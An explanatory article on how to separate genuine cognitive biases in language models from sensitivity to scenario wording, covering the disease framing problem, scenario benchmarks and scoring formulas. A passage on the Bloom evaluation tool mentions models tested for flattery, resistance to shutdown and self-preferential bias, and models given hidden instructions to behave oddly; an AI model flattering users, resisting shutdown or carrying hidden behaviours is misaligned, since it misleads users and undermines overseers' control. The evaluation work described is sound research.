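# How to tell a bias from sensitivity to scenario wording in tests of language models

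## What a bias test measures and why one scenario is not enough

A bias test checks whether a feature that ought to be irrelevant changes a decision. The tester writes two versions of a question that differ only in that feature and compares the answers. The feature may be an arbitrary number that pulls a later estimate toward it (anchoring), a description of the same outcomes as losses instead of gains (framing) or, in a test for social bias, the applicant's name on an otherwise unchanged CV. Psychologists developed the method to study people. Researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask them for advice on treatments, investments and job applicants.

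### The disease problem

Much of the work on framing goes back to a scenario in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people for certain and a program with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the sure program. A second group of 155 read the same introduction, but their options described the outcomes in terms of deaths. Under the sure program 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% took the sure program.

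If 600 lives are at stake, saving 200 and losing 400 are the same outcome, and both programs save 200 people on average. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, since some people like certainty and others will take the chance, but it is hard to defend switching between them when only the wording changes. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman say that this switch violates "invariance", the rule that different descriptions of one choice problem should lead to the same preference. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, applies this idea to language models and defines bias as susceptibility to the irrelevant feature, without judging whether either answer is good. A bias of this kind can therefore be shown only by a difference between two sets of a model's answers, not by a single answer.

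Several parts of the disease problem can change independently. The *decision structure* is the set of options, outcomes, probabilities and information that determine which choices are reasonable. Here, the choice is between keeping a third of 600 units for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of keeping them all. The *cover story* is the roles, setting, subject matter and names, in this case a government, an epidemic and human lives. The *bias trigger* is the feature that differs between the versions, here the loss wording. The matched versions are called the *control* and the *treatment*. Every description has some frame, so the choice of control in a framing test is a matter of convention. Below, the gain wording is the control.

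A *paradigm* is the part of a bias test that stays the same when the story changes. It consists of a decision structure, one manipulated feature, and the shift that the bias predicts, such as more gambling under loss wording. A *scenario* is the concrete item given to a model, which presents the paradigm through one cover story in one wording.

Early tests of language models mostly used famous scenarios unchanged. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 twelve classic vignettes, though not the disease problem. It answered six correctly, and all twelve answers were ones a person might have given. Small edits then led it badly astray. For example, when Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards in a well-known logic puzzle, GPT-3 picked the wrong ones. They suspected that the model had met the originals in its training data, and went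 on to test choices between bare gambles, where they found a framing effect. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, avoided copied items by using 200 new ones, 150 of them trick arithmetic questions. A late version of GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of the arithmetic questions, and GPT-4 to none. Those models are long out of date, but familiar items and fragile wording are still concerns for this kind of test.

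### Five explanations for one shift

Suppose a current model reads both versions of the disease problem many times, and its choices shift by 50 points between them, as people's did. A general framing bias would produce that shift, but so would a reaction to this particular story, perhaps to the mention of deaths, or to the exact sentences. The model might also be recalling a famous experiment and its published result. If the tester had collected only a few answers, the shift might be run-to-run variation, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. These explanations all fit the result from this one scenario, but they predict different results when the test changes.

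| Explanation | New cover story, same decision structure | Same story, new phrasing | Identical prompts sent again |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bias | Shift recurs in the same direction | Shift recurs | Shift recurs |
| Reaction to this story | Shift shrinks, vanishes or reverses | Shift recurs | Shift recurs |
| Reaction to this wording | Shift recurs only if the decisive phrase carries over | Shift changes | Shift recurs |
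| Recall of a famous experiment | Shift vanishes once the story no longer resembles the original | Shift recurs while the original is recognisable | Shift recurs |
| Run-to-run variation | No consistent shift | No consistent shift | Shift averages out toward zero |

Sending the prompts again is easy, but it deals only with the last row. Rephrasing deals with wording. Neither can separate a general bias from a reaction to the story, however many answers the tester collects, because both explanations predict the same answers until the story changes. Recall is harder to isolate and needs its own tests, since a new cover story removes the famous text and the original subject matter together. Recall can also hide a bias, because a model that recognises the experiment may give the consistent answer that people approve of, yet show the bias in a less famous story. More than one explanation can apply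 at once. A 50-point shift might combine 20 points of general bias with 30 points of reaction to the word "die".

Even in people, the framing effect depends partly on the story. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996), in *An information processing view of framing effects*, gave 320 students eight problems with the structure of the disease problem, four about lives and four about property. In the plain versions, 64% of choices went to the safe option under gain wording and 36% under loss wording. Other students read versions that explained why saving some meant losing the rest. In the disease story, for instance, there was only enough medicine for 200 patients, and sharing it among all 600 might save no one. With these explanations, the figures were 48% and 46%, and the framing effect disappeared. One reading is that readers of the plain version never took "200 saved" to mean "400 dead", so the gain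 and loss wordings did not pose the same decision to them. Bless, Betsch and Franzen (1997), in *Framing the framing effect*, presented the disease problem as either a medical or a statistical problem, and preferences reversed only with the medical introduction. A tester who had used only one of these versions would have got the wrong idea of how general the effect is.

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) put the same choice between a sure thing and a gamble into four stories: a disease outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They also wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the frame. When the models answered directly, the framing gap varied between phrasings by 7 points in the steadiest model and by 50 in the least steady. Sampling noise accounts for only a few points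 of that variation.

Run-to-run variation looks smaller than the effect of framing, at least in the one side-by-side comparison. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, asked three models for advice on 32 high-stakes decisions, three times per prompt. Answers to the identical prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons. Answers to prompts that stated the same probability once as a gain and once as a loss disagreed in 34.3%, a difference too large for chance alone to explain.

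### The mean and the spread

Changing the story gives the tester several shifts instead of one, and these need a summary. For a scenario *j* in the framing paradigm, the *scenario effect* is the shift between its control and its treatment:

$$d_j = p_j(\text{sure option} \mid \text{gain wording}) - p_j(\text{sure option} \mid \text{loss wording})$$

A positive *d* means a shift in the direction that the bias predicts. In the disease problem with people, *d* is 72 − 22 = 50 percentage points. Across many scenarios, the mean effect gives the average size of the bias, and the *between-scenario spread*, τ (tau), is the standard deviation of the true scenario effects. With 30 answers to each version, chance gives an observed effect a standard error of up to about 13 points, so observed effects would vary even if the true ones were all equal. Separating this chance variation from true differences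 between scenarios requires statistical estimation.

A constructed example shows why the mean is not enough. Two models go through the same eight scenarios, with so many runs that chance plays no part. Model A shifts by 20 points in every scenario. Model B shifts by 80 points in two of them and by nothing in the other six. Both average 20 points. For model A, τ is 0. For model B it is

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times (80-20)^2 + 6 \times (0-20)^2}{8}} \approx 35 \text{ points}$$

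"Shifts by about 20 points under loss wording" is a fair description of model A and helps predict its next answer. Model B never shifts by about 20 points. It shifts massively in two scenarios and not at all in the rest, so the obvious next step is to find out what those two have in common. They may both involve deaths, or both come from textbooks.

A tester with only one scenario gets the right answer for model A, whichever of the eight it is. For model B, a scenario drawn at random gives 80 points a quarter of the time and 0 the rest of the time, and the tester can't tell from either result that the other was possible. Testers also don't choose scenarios at random. They tend to begin with the famous example, and if that is one of the two that give 80 points, model B will be reported in the literature as having a very large framing bias.

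Something similar appeared in Chandramouli and Gernand's four stories. In part of their experiment, the models could first read two to four cards with more details about the options. The scenario effects in those runs, in percentage points, were as follows for two of the six models.

| Cover story | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 27 | 53 |
| Reserve fund | 0 | 79 |
| Storm damage | 1 | 40 |
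| Wildfire | 0 | 42 |

GPT-4.1 looks like model B. Its whole effect comes from the outbreak story, the one closest to the textbook problem, and Chandramouli and Gernand could not tell whether the model was responding to a familiar pattern or to the explicit mention of deaths. GPT-4o-mini is closer to model A because it shifts strongly in every story, although the shift is about twice as large for the reserve fund as for the storm. The contrast between the two models also depends on the cards, most of which gave reasons against the gamble. Without the cards, GPT-4.1 had an average gap of 62 points, far more than the outbreak story alone could have produced, so an effect that appears in only one story may appear in others when the conditions change.

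### "Genuine bias" as a claim about new scenarios

Two scenarios are *structurally equivalent* if a reasonable reader would see the same decision structure in both. Here, a *genuine bias* means a shift in a predicted direction that recurs across structurally equivalent scenarios, including new ones. Someone who says that a model "has a framing bias" is therefore predicting how it will respond to scenarios it hasn't been tested on. A result from one scenario is weak evidence for that prediction, just as one patient's recovery is weak evidence that a drug works.

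Studies of current models can reach conflicting results when they use few scenarios. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on choices built from three pairs of gambles. Conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, while reasoning models, which had training in mathematical reasoning, were not. Kraishan tested seven models, including reasoning models, on five framing items from an existing benchmark, and found that all seven shifted in the opposite direction from people. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested shifted in the same direction as people. Different models and scoring may explain part of the disagreement, but the items are also a likely cause, because changing them can change the result even when the models stay the same. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025)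 reports tests of six systems on software-engineering dilemmas generated by three models. Sensitivity to framing was 39% on one model's dilemmas and 5% on another's. Sensitivity to anchoring was above 11% for every system on one set and near zero on the others.

Testing more models does not make up for having too few scenarios. Kraishan separates claims about models from claims about a bias, and the loss-aversion results show why. The average score was −0.59 on a scale from −1 to +1, the furthest from zero in the study, and all seven models leaned the same way. Yet results varied so much across the five items that the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to +0.03. The finding is solid for those seven models on those five items, but we don't know what a sixth item would show. This is why researchers have moved to large scenario benchmarks. For example, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested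 45 models on 220 templates in *The Bias is in the Details*.

A shift that does not generalise to other scenarios may still be real, and it may do harm. If an agency uses a model to compare responses to epidemics, a 27-point swing in the outbreak scenario matters even if the model is steady about reserve funds and wildfires. In the main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, with seven models and 240 scenarios from health care, finance, careers and consumer law, the frame changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Outright reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. The model may therefore advise against a treatment when a patient asks about a 40% chance of failure, but stay neutral if the patient mentions the 60% chance of success instead.

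The same goes for social bias. If a model marks down applicants with certain names for childcare jobs but not for other jobs, the average effect of those names over fifty occupations will be close to zero, even though every applicant with one of those names gets a lower mark for a childcare job. It would be wrong to describe that model as either unbiased or biased against these applicants in general.

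## Building many scenarios around one fixed test

A tester can get hundreds of scenarios for one paradigm by writing the test once, leaving gaps for the story, and filling them differently each time. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) produced 30,000 tests for 30 biases this way in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. Other researchers, including Kraishan, have since taken items from this collection, so any flaw in its design carries over into their studies.

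### From template to test

The anchoring test starts from two templates. In the control, the model reads that it is a manager of some type at some organisation and must decide how much of a resource to devote to one purpose. It then picks one of eleven allocation levels, from 0% to 100%. The treatment adds one question to the same text, just before the choice, asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than a certain percentage, which is the anchor.

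Each gap has an instruction for filling it. The instruction for the manager's task calls for a single resource and a single purpose, and forbids numbers. A number in the story could itself act as an anchor in both the control and the treatment.

One finished test from the dataset came about as follows:

1. The story was that of a marketing manager at a telecommunications company, planning the launch of a new service package on social media.
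2. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the story and the template and filled the gaps. For the manager's task it wrote "allocate a budget for promoting the new service package on social media platforms".
3. The program copied the text of every shared gap from the control into the treatment. Otherwise GPT-4o might have written about a product launch in one version and a hiring round in the other, and nobody could have told the effect of the anchor from the effect of the story.
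4. A random number generator supplied the anchor, 87.
5. The model under test answered the control and the treatment in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. It was free to reason before choosing. A second call to the same model then extracted the chosen option from its reply.

A formula turns the two answers into a score. The options appear in reverse order in a random half of the tests, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list.

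The cover stories, which Malberg and colleagues call "scenarios", come from a standard classification of companies into 25 industry groups. GPT-4o named eight common manager positions for each group and then invented a decision for each position, which gives 200 stories. Malberg and colleagues read them all and regenerated the stories for three industry groups where they found implausible ones. They paired each of 30 biases with every story and sampled each pairing five times, for a total of 30,000 tests, or 1,000 per bias. The five samples mainly vary inserted values such as the anchor, so the 1,000 anchoring tests cover only 200 stories.

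Some tests change a detail that appears in both versions instead of adding a trigger to one. For status quo bias, both versions label one of two options as the current state of affairs, and the treatment moves the label to the other option. A model whose choice follows the label shows the bias. For framing, the model evaluates something described by a percentage, for instance a success rate in the control and the matching failure rate in the treatment. This is a different paradigm from the disease problem because it involves no gamble.

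In a few tests, the two versions differ in more than an irrelevant feature. The control for information bias (the urge to gather information that cannot change the decision) measures how confident the model is about going ahead with a plan, while the treatment measures how much more information it needs. A careful manager could reasonably give a high answer to both, and the test would count that as bias. For survivorship bias, the control gives the frequency of some characteristic among both good and bad cases, while the treatment gives it only for the good cases. The model therefore has less information in the treatment, which may justify some change in its answer.

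To check the dataset, Malberg and colleagues read 300 of the tests, ten per bias, and found three with flaws that could affect the result. That suggests a flaw rate of about 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. The check is much weaker for any single bias, because finding no flaws in ten tests is compatible with a flaw rate as high as 26%. An automated check covered seven biases whose instructions a program can verify, such as the ban on numbers. Four of the seven passed completely, and the lowest pass rate was 96.7%. Anchoring passed 98.4% of its 1,000 tests, so about 16 contain a stray number. Both checks cover whether the inserted text follows its instruction, but not whether all the stories pose the same decision.

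They also measured how much the texts resemble each other using Self-BLEU, an index of shared word sequences. Lower values mean more variety. The dataset scored 0.72, while the two largest earlier collections both scored 0.96. One of those collections used student admissions as the setting for every test.

### The score and its dependence on the baseline

In its most common form, the score is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

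Here *a*₁ is the answer to the control and *a*₂ is the answer to the treatment. The factor *k* is +1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the predicted direction gives a positive score. The score ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means no change.

Dividing by the larger answer lets the tester compare tests with different scales, but also makes the score depend on the model's starting answer. Suppose a trigger raises the model's answer by two points on a seven-point scale in each of three stories.

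| Control answer | Treatment answer | Ratio score | Shift as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The model reacts to the trigger the same way each time, yet the first story appears to show more than twice as much bias as the third. Baselines often differ between stories. A manager in a chemical plant will probably rate a safety proposal higher than a manager in an advertising agency would, with or without a trigger. If half the stories start at 1 and the other half at 5, a constant two-point shift produces a mean score of 0.48 and a between-scenario spread of 0.19 that comes entirely from the formula.

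The ratio has some merit when the answer is a sum of money. Going from 10% of a budget to 30% triples the spending, while going from 70% to 90% raises it by less than a third. On a seven-point rating scale, however, there is no reason to treat a 3 as three times a 1.

The general form of the score, which measures each answer's distance from a reference point, has the same problem. If the reference point is 90%, close to the anchor of 87, a move from 40% to 60% reduces the distance from 50 points to 30 and scores 0.40. A move from 60% to 80% reduces it from 30 to 10 and scores 0.67, although both moves are 20 points toward the anchor.

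The last column of the table shows the alternative that Kraishan uses, which divides the shift by the length of the scale. A shift of a given size then gets the same score from any baseline. The scale still has a ceiling, and a model that already answers 6 out of 7 can rise by only one point, so the tester should also report the control answers.

Averaging bias scores without their signs mixes bias with erratic answering. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. Without the signs, its average was 0.54, higher than that of any real model, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.41.

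This affects how to read *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), which placed items for nine of the biases inside a conversation. A neutral message from the user before the decision raised the average unsigned score by 0.02 to 0.09 in seven models and lowered it by 0.10 in the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The conversation clearly changed the answers, but the unsigned score can't show whether it made the seven models more biased or just less steady.

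### Results from 2024, and a later test of reasoning

The main results cover 20 models available in 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, which are now several generations old. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. The average score across models was 0.54 for information bias, 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion. Information bias, the highest, is also the one whose control and treatment use different questions. Two biases were strongly reversed compared with people. The models tended to prefer the new option to the status quo, and to sell losing investments before winning ones.

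Models differed widely on some biases. For in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group, GPT-4o scored 0.00 and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85. Neither size nor general capability clearly predicted the scores. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, looked surprisingly unbiased, but it also failed to choose any option in a third of the tests, so a low score can mean only that a model did not follow the question.

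These figures are averages over 200 stories, so they leave open how far the bias varied from one story to the next.

In October 2026, Kraishan used 30 of the items, five for each of six biases, to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias. The idea comes from a common theory in psychology that attributes biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. Kraishan compared reasoning models from four families with versions that answer directly, and limited the reasoning to different lengths, up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each model answered each version of an item ten times at each setting, for 12,350 calls in all.

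Reasoning did not reduce bias. The reasoning models' shifts, ignoring direction, were 0.03 larger than their counterparts' on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07). No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer. But the amount of reasoning varied less than the settings suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 620 tokens on average even when it could have used 8,192, GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting that allowed reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 did not follow the limits. The study therefore provides little evidence about reasoning much longer than 3,400 tokens.

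Instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering may have reduced anchoring. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 from an average of about 0.16, and with so few items the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

The directions of the biases are harder to interpret. Kraishan found that only anchoring shifted answers in the human direction. Framing scored −0.34, whereas Malberg and colleagues had found +0.41 with items from the same pool. Kraishan mentions newer models, the small number of items and the averaging over ten runs as possible reasons, but a simpler one should be ruled out first, which is that the two formulas may have opposite signs. The common form of Malberg's score subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's formula subtracts the control from the treatment and multiplies by the benchmark's own *k*. If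 *k* is the same in both, a shift that is positive under the first formula is negative under the second. Kraishan states that positive scores mean the human direction, so the analysis code may correct for this, but the printed formula does not. Until someone checks, the reversal is weak evidence that models react to frames in the opposite way from people. This problem does not affect the finding about reasoning, which uses the size of the shifts and not their direction.

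In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored items from the same dataset by another measure, the mean shift in percentage points from control to treatment. Three models had shifts of −2.7, −4.3 and −7.7 points. An average like this can hide a good deal of bias in a mixed set of items, because a high anchor should raise the answer and a low anchor should lower it. The two effects cancel unless the scorer first aligns their directions.

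### Three other sources of scenarios

Knipper and colleagues developed 220 templates with psychologists, covering eight biases with 20 to 40 templates each. In one, a craftsman wants to know the average weight of a construction tool. A program makes 25 variants of each template by filling in details, such as the craft and the tool, from word lists and calculating any numbers from formulas. It presents each variant at five levels of detail, which gives 27,500 prompts. No language model writes any of the text, so the experts know exactly what a prompt can contain. However, each new situation takes up the experts' time, because a person has to write it.

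This design's main weakness is that it has no matched control. Knipper and colleagues count how often a model gives the answer that the bias predicts, and the rates ranged from 17.8% to 57.3%. One of their examples offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first is the better choice, because 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, and picking the second counts as framing bias. But a model that chose at random would also pick the second surgeon half the time, and a model that is bad at subtraction might pick the second too. A version that gave both figures as success rates would distinguish these cases.

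The share of biased answers also varied with the level of detail. For availability bias, the tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come to mind easily, it fell from 28% at the first level to 13% at the fourth. For overattribution, the tendency to blame behaviour on character and overlook circumstances, it rose from 33% at the first level to 48% at the third.

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* uses a protocol called *PROBE-SWE*, in which a language model writes most of the scenarios. The protocol starts from 16 handmade pairs of software-engineering dilemmas, two for each of eight biases, based on problems reported in field studies of developers. The model writes new pairs on the same pattern, each with a neutral version and a version that contains biased cues. It also translates both versions into Prolog, a programming language in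 which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives the conclusion. The protocol keeps a pair only if both programs reach the same decision in the same number of steps. Further filters remove pairs whose two versions differ too much, dilemmas that the model cannot reconstruct from the program, and dilemmas whose neutral version it answers inconsistently.

Most candidates failed. Keeping 800 pairs meant discarding 2,960 candidates with GPT-4.1 Mini, 4,472 with GPT-4o Mini and 7,417 with a DeepSeek model. Three experts then read a sample of 120 surviving dilemmas. By majority vote, they found that the two versions described the same task in 99% of cases, and that the cues favoured the wrong option only in the biased version in 98%. The programs were less reliable, and only 88% matched their dilemmas. Proving that two programs are equivalent shows little about the dilemmas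 if one program leaves out something in the text.

The filters also remove close calls, because they keep a dilemma only if it has a right answer that the generating model gives in at least four of five attempts. Close calls are where a small nudge would most easily change the decision and where people probably most want advice. A benchmark with these filters may therefore understate how much a bias matters in hard decisions.

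Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, does not use templates. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. In the first, a model analyses a written description of a behaviour, such as flattery or resistance to shutdown. The second stage invents situations that might bring out the behaviour. In the third, a model plays the user and simulates any software tools while the tested model responds, often over several turns. In the fourth, a judge model rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and took only a few days to design and generate the tests.

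To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways. The tool distinguished nine of the ten altered models from the ordinary ones. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour, but weaker evidence for the exact rates, which depend on the helper models. For one odd behaviour, the altered and ordinary models differed by about 1 point when GPT-5 played the user and by about 6 points with other helpers.

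Bloom lacks the comparison central to a bias test in the sense used here. Its creators warn that it cannot guarantee a change of exactly one word between two cases. One of its four behaviours is self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when it should judge neutrally. An earlier Anthropic evaluation measured how much more often a model chose an option once a label attributed it to that model, so it had, in effect, a control and a treatment. Bloom counts how often the model chooses its own option, which even a neutral judge would do a third of the time with three equally good options. Both methods ranked four Claude models in the same order, so the missing control did not visibly affect the ranking, but Bloom's count alone does not show the size of the bias.

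The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Control | Variety | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates filled by a model (Malberg and colleagues) | High for most biases, because the versions share their text | 200 stories, all about managers | Low: short texts with fixed options | Under $800 for all model calls |
| Expert templates with word lists (Knipper and colleagues) | Full control of the text, but no matched version | 220 situations, varied by swapping words and numbers | Medium: everyday questions, free answers | Much expert time |
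| Machine variants with a logic check (PROBE-SWE) | High, as far as the translation is accurate | About 2,400 dilemmas from 16 seeds, all about software | Medium: based on reported problems, but only with clear answers | Four to nine discarded pairs for each one kept |
| Free generation (Bloom) | Low: texts differ between runs and models | Open-ended | High: whole conversations, simulated tools | A few days of work, several models per conversation |

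A tester can combine Bloom's range of stories with Malberg's comparison. Bloom has a mode for fixed, single-turn prompts, so the tester can use it to generate the situations and then put each one into a control and a treatment template. This combined test would not include long conversations.

### Different nouns, same kind of story

Generated stories reflect the model that wrote them. GPT-4o wrote Malberg's tests and was also one of the models tested. Malberg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given it an unfair advantage, but they expect the advantage to be small because the templates leave the writer little freedom. The evidence on such advantages is mixed and comes mostly from tests of ability. In *Silencer* (2025), models generally did better on benchmarks they had written themselves, by an average of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4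 did worse on scenarios it had written (0.31) than on Gemini's (0.39). Those scenarios had not been through the usual checks for solvability, which may have lowered all the scores, but the models ranked in much the same order whichever model wrote the scenarios.

A bias test usually has no hidden answer, so the greater concern is the habits of the model that writes the scenarios. The *PROBE-SWE* results, for example, changed sharply with the generating model. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions about politics, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Quality also varies. In *CuBEs* (2026), people compared pairs of scenarios written by five models and preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 80% of its comparisons, but GPT-5.1's in only 27.5%. A tester should therefore use more than one model to write scenarios and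 report the results for each separately, since a pooled average would hide these differences.

Using more language models to write the scenarios may add less variety than one would hope. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves in open-ended writing and also resemble one another. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, a standard by which any group of writers would look alike. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the models' answers more diverse. The original study had no human answers for comparison, but a later one, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), did. It found the similarity generally widespread across 23 models and 13 languages, and in its plots the models' answers form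 dense clusters while the human answers spread thinly over the same area. So the models probably are more alike than people, but a tester can reduce the similarity by asking for particular kinds of story instead of just "another one".

Malberg's 200 stories are all about managers because the project set out to study managerial decisions. The method can also be used in other settings, and an example in the appendix has a cardiologist choosing between surgery and medication after hearing which option most colleagues favour. But the published scores are evidence only about business settings. With the extra information cards, GPT-4.1 showed its framing effect only in the story about a disease outbreak. A benchmark of 200 business decisions could miss an effect like that.

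Text-diversity scores measure differences in wording, so they do not show whether the situations differ. For example, a story about a telecommunications manager setting a promotion budget shares few nouns with one about a hospital manager setting a maintenance budget. The score counts them as varied, although in both a professional divides an organisation's money and nobody is in danger. Changing "200 machines" to "200 patients" in the hospital story would barely alter the text, but a model might well treat the two versions differently. Knipper's word lists are an extreme case, since a carpenter with a hammer and a plumber with a wrench count as separate prompts although the situation is hardly different. Bloom makes the distinction explicit through a diversity setting. At 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct situations and four small variations of each.

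A better way to get variety is to decide in advance which features of a story might affect the answer and ask for stories that cover them. These features might include whether lives or money are at stake, whether the decision affects the person making it or someone else, and whether the setting is familiar. Using several sources also helps. The scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a benchmark of model behaviour under pressure, come from a mix of Bloom, an automated tool that probes models for unexpected behaviour, and people who worked from documented incidents. Incidents are especially useful because they can supply situations that neither a model nor a psychologist would have thought of. But the more the stories vary, the more likely some are to change the decision as well as the setting.

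## Checking that every scenario poses the same decision

A new cover story can change how the reader understands the outcomes, the probabilities or the decision-maker's duties, and a different answer may then be reasonable. For instance, a reader may well be less willing to sacrifice some patients to save others than to do the same with machines.

The control and treatment versions of a scenario must pose the same decision, because otherwise the shift between them may be a sensible response to a real difference. The decision must also stay the same from story to story, or the tester will learn little about how general the bias is from a large shift in one story and a small shift in another. A story that makes readers more cautious in both versions does less harm, since the tester measures the difference between the versions. But if 95% of readers already choose the sure option under the loss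 wording, the gain wording can add at most 5 percentage points, and the story will seem to show almost no framing effect.

### Stories that change the choice

In *Islanders and hostages* (1997, first published in 1988), Wagenaar, Keren and Lichtenstein retold a decision with the structure of the disease problem as different stories. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger count eleven of them in *Out of sight* (2014). The reader was either a public health officer or one of the islanders at risk, and the potential victims were either islanders with a disease or children held hostage by terrorists. According to Tada and Weber in *Representing Psychological Dimensions of Decisions* (1998), changing the role and the victims had a profound effect on people's choices, while adding pictures had none.

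There are several possible reasons. Wagenaar and colleagues suggested that changing the story works like changing the frame. Tada and Weber suggest that some topics may lead people to decide in a different way. Readers may also have added facts of their own. Terrorists might break a deal, whereas a disease has no intentions, so a reader could doubt the stated odds only in the hostage story. For that reader, the two stories contain different gambles, even though the stated numbers are identical.

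It is hard to guess which details will matter. In a pilot study by Jou and colleagues, some students had to imagine being the captain of a sinking ship, and others read the same story without that instruction. The two groups' choices did not differ, although the reader's role had mattered a great deal in the stories about islanders and hostages.

Whether lives or property were at risk mattered much more. In their main experiment, Jou and colleagues put lives at risk from a disease, a shipwreck, a volcano or a hurricane. The property at risk was a cargo of precious metal, an investment, a rental deposit or the assets of a bankrupt company. Across all versions, students took the sure option in 36% of choices about lives and 61% of choices about property. Many explained their choices about lives by saying that everyone should have an equal chance of being saved, which only the gamble offers.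 Many wrote that "money is money" when explaining their choices about property. Both positions are reasonable, so the gap between lives and property is not evidence of bias.

A small addition to a scenario can change what kind of decision people think they are making. Medin and Bazerman (1999), in *Broadening behavioral decision research*, describe an experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick in which participants ran businesses that could cooperate to control pollution. Participants cooperated less when there was a small penalty for polluting. Most saw the decision as ethical or personal without the penalty, but as a business decision with it. Adding a fine to make a test scenario more realistic might therefore also change the decision it poses.

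Tada and Weber asked 78 students to sort 50 everyday decisions into groups by similarity, without defining similarity. The students' groups mostly followed subject matter, such as study and work, relationships, or money, but importance and complexity also helped explain the sorting. It is useful to compare scenarios on all three features, because a table of outcomes and probabilities leaves them out.

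Differences between topics are easily mistaken for limits on a bias. Heilman and Miclea found framing effects in problems about health and about nature and objects, but not in financial ones, and the effect also varied between problems on the same topic. They suggest that emotional reactions may explain the pattern, in which case the bias really is weaker in finance. But the same pattern would appear if readers had understood the financial options better, so a tester should check how readers understood each problem before looking for a psychological explanation.

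### Whether "200 saved" means "400 dead"

In the main experiment by Jou and colleagues, the framing effect fell from 28 points to 2 once the problems included an explanation of why saving some meant losing the rest. In a second experiment, 160 students each answered one problem, then spent several minutes interpreting two obscure passages on other subjects. They were then asked for the number their problem had left out, which was the number lost if it had given the number saved, and vice versa. With the explanation, 89% got it right, compared with 41% without it. Nearly all the students still remembered the number their problem had stated, so poor memory was not the reason for the wrong answers.

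The choices in this second experiment, with 20 students behind each percentage, were as follows.

| Problems | Sure option, gain wording | Sure option, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lives, no explanation | 65% | 10% |
| Property, no explanation | 75% | 35% |
| Lives, with explanation | 25% | 15% |
| Property, with explanation | 70% | 65% |

When lives were at stake, the explanation led most readers of the gain wording to gamble, as readers of the loss wording already did. When property was at stake, it led most readers of the loss wording to play safe, as readers of the gain wording already did. The remaining gaps between the wordings, 10 and 5 points, could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

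These results could mean that the explanation removed a bias. The original problem gives 600 expected deaths, so anyone can work out that saving 200 leaves 400 dead, and people who skip this step choose based on the wording. The results could also mean that the gain and loss wordings never posed the same decision. The sure option in the gain wording leaves open what happens to the other 400 people. They might die much later, or something else might save them, and a reader who thinks so has a good reason to prefer that option to one under which 400 people will die.

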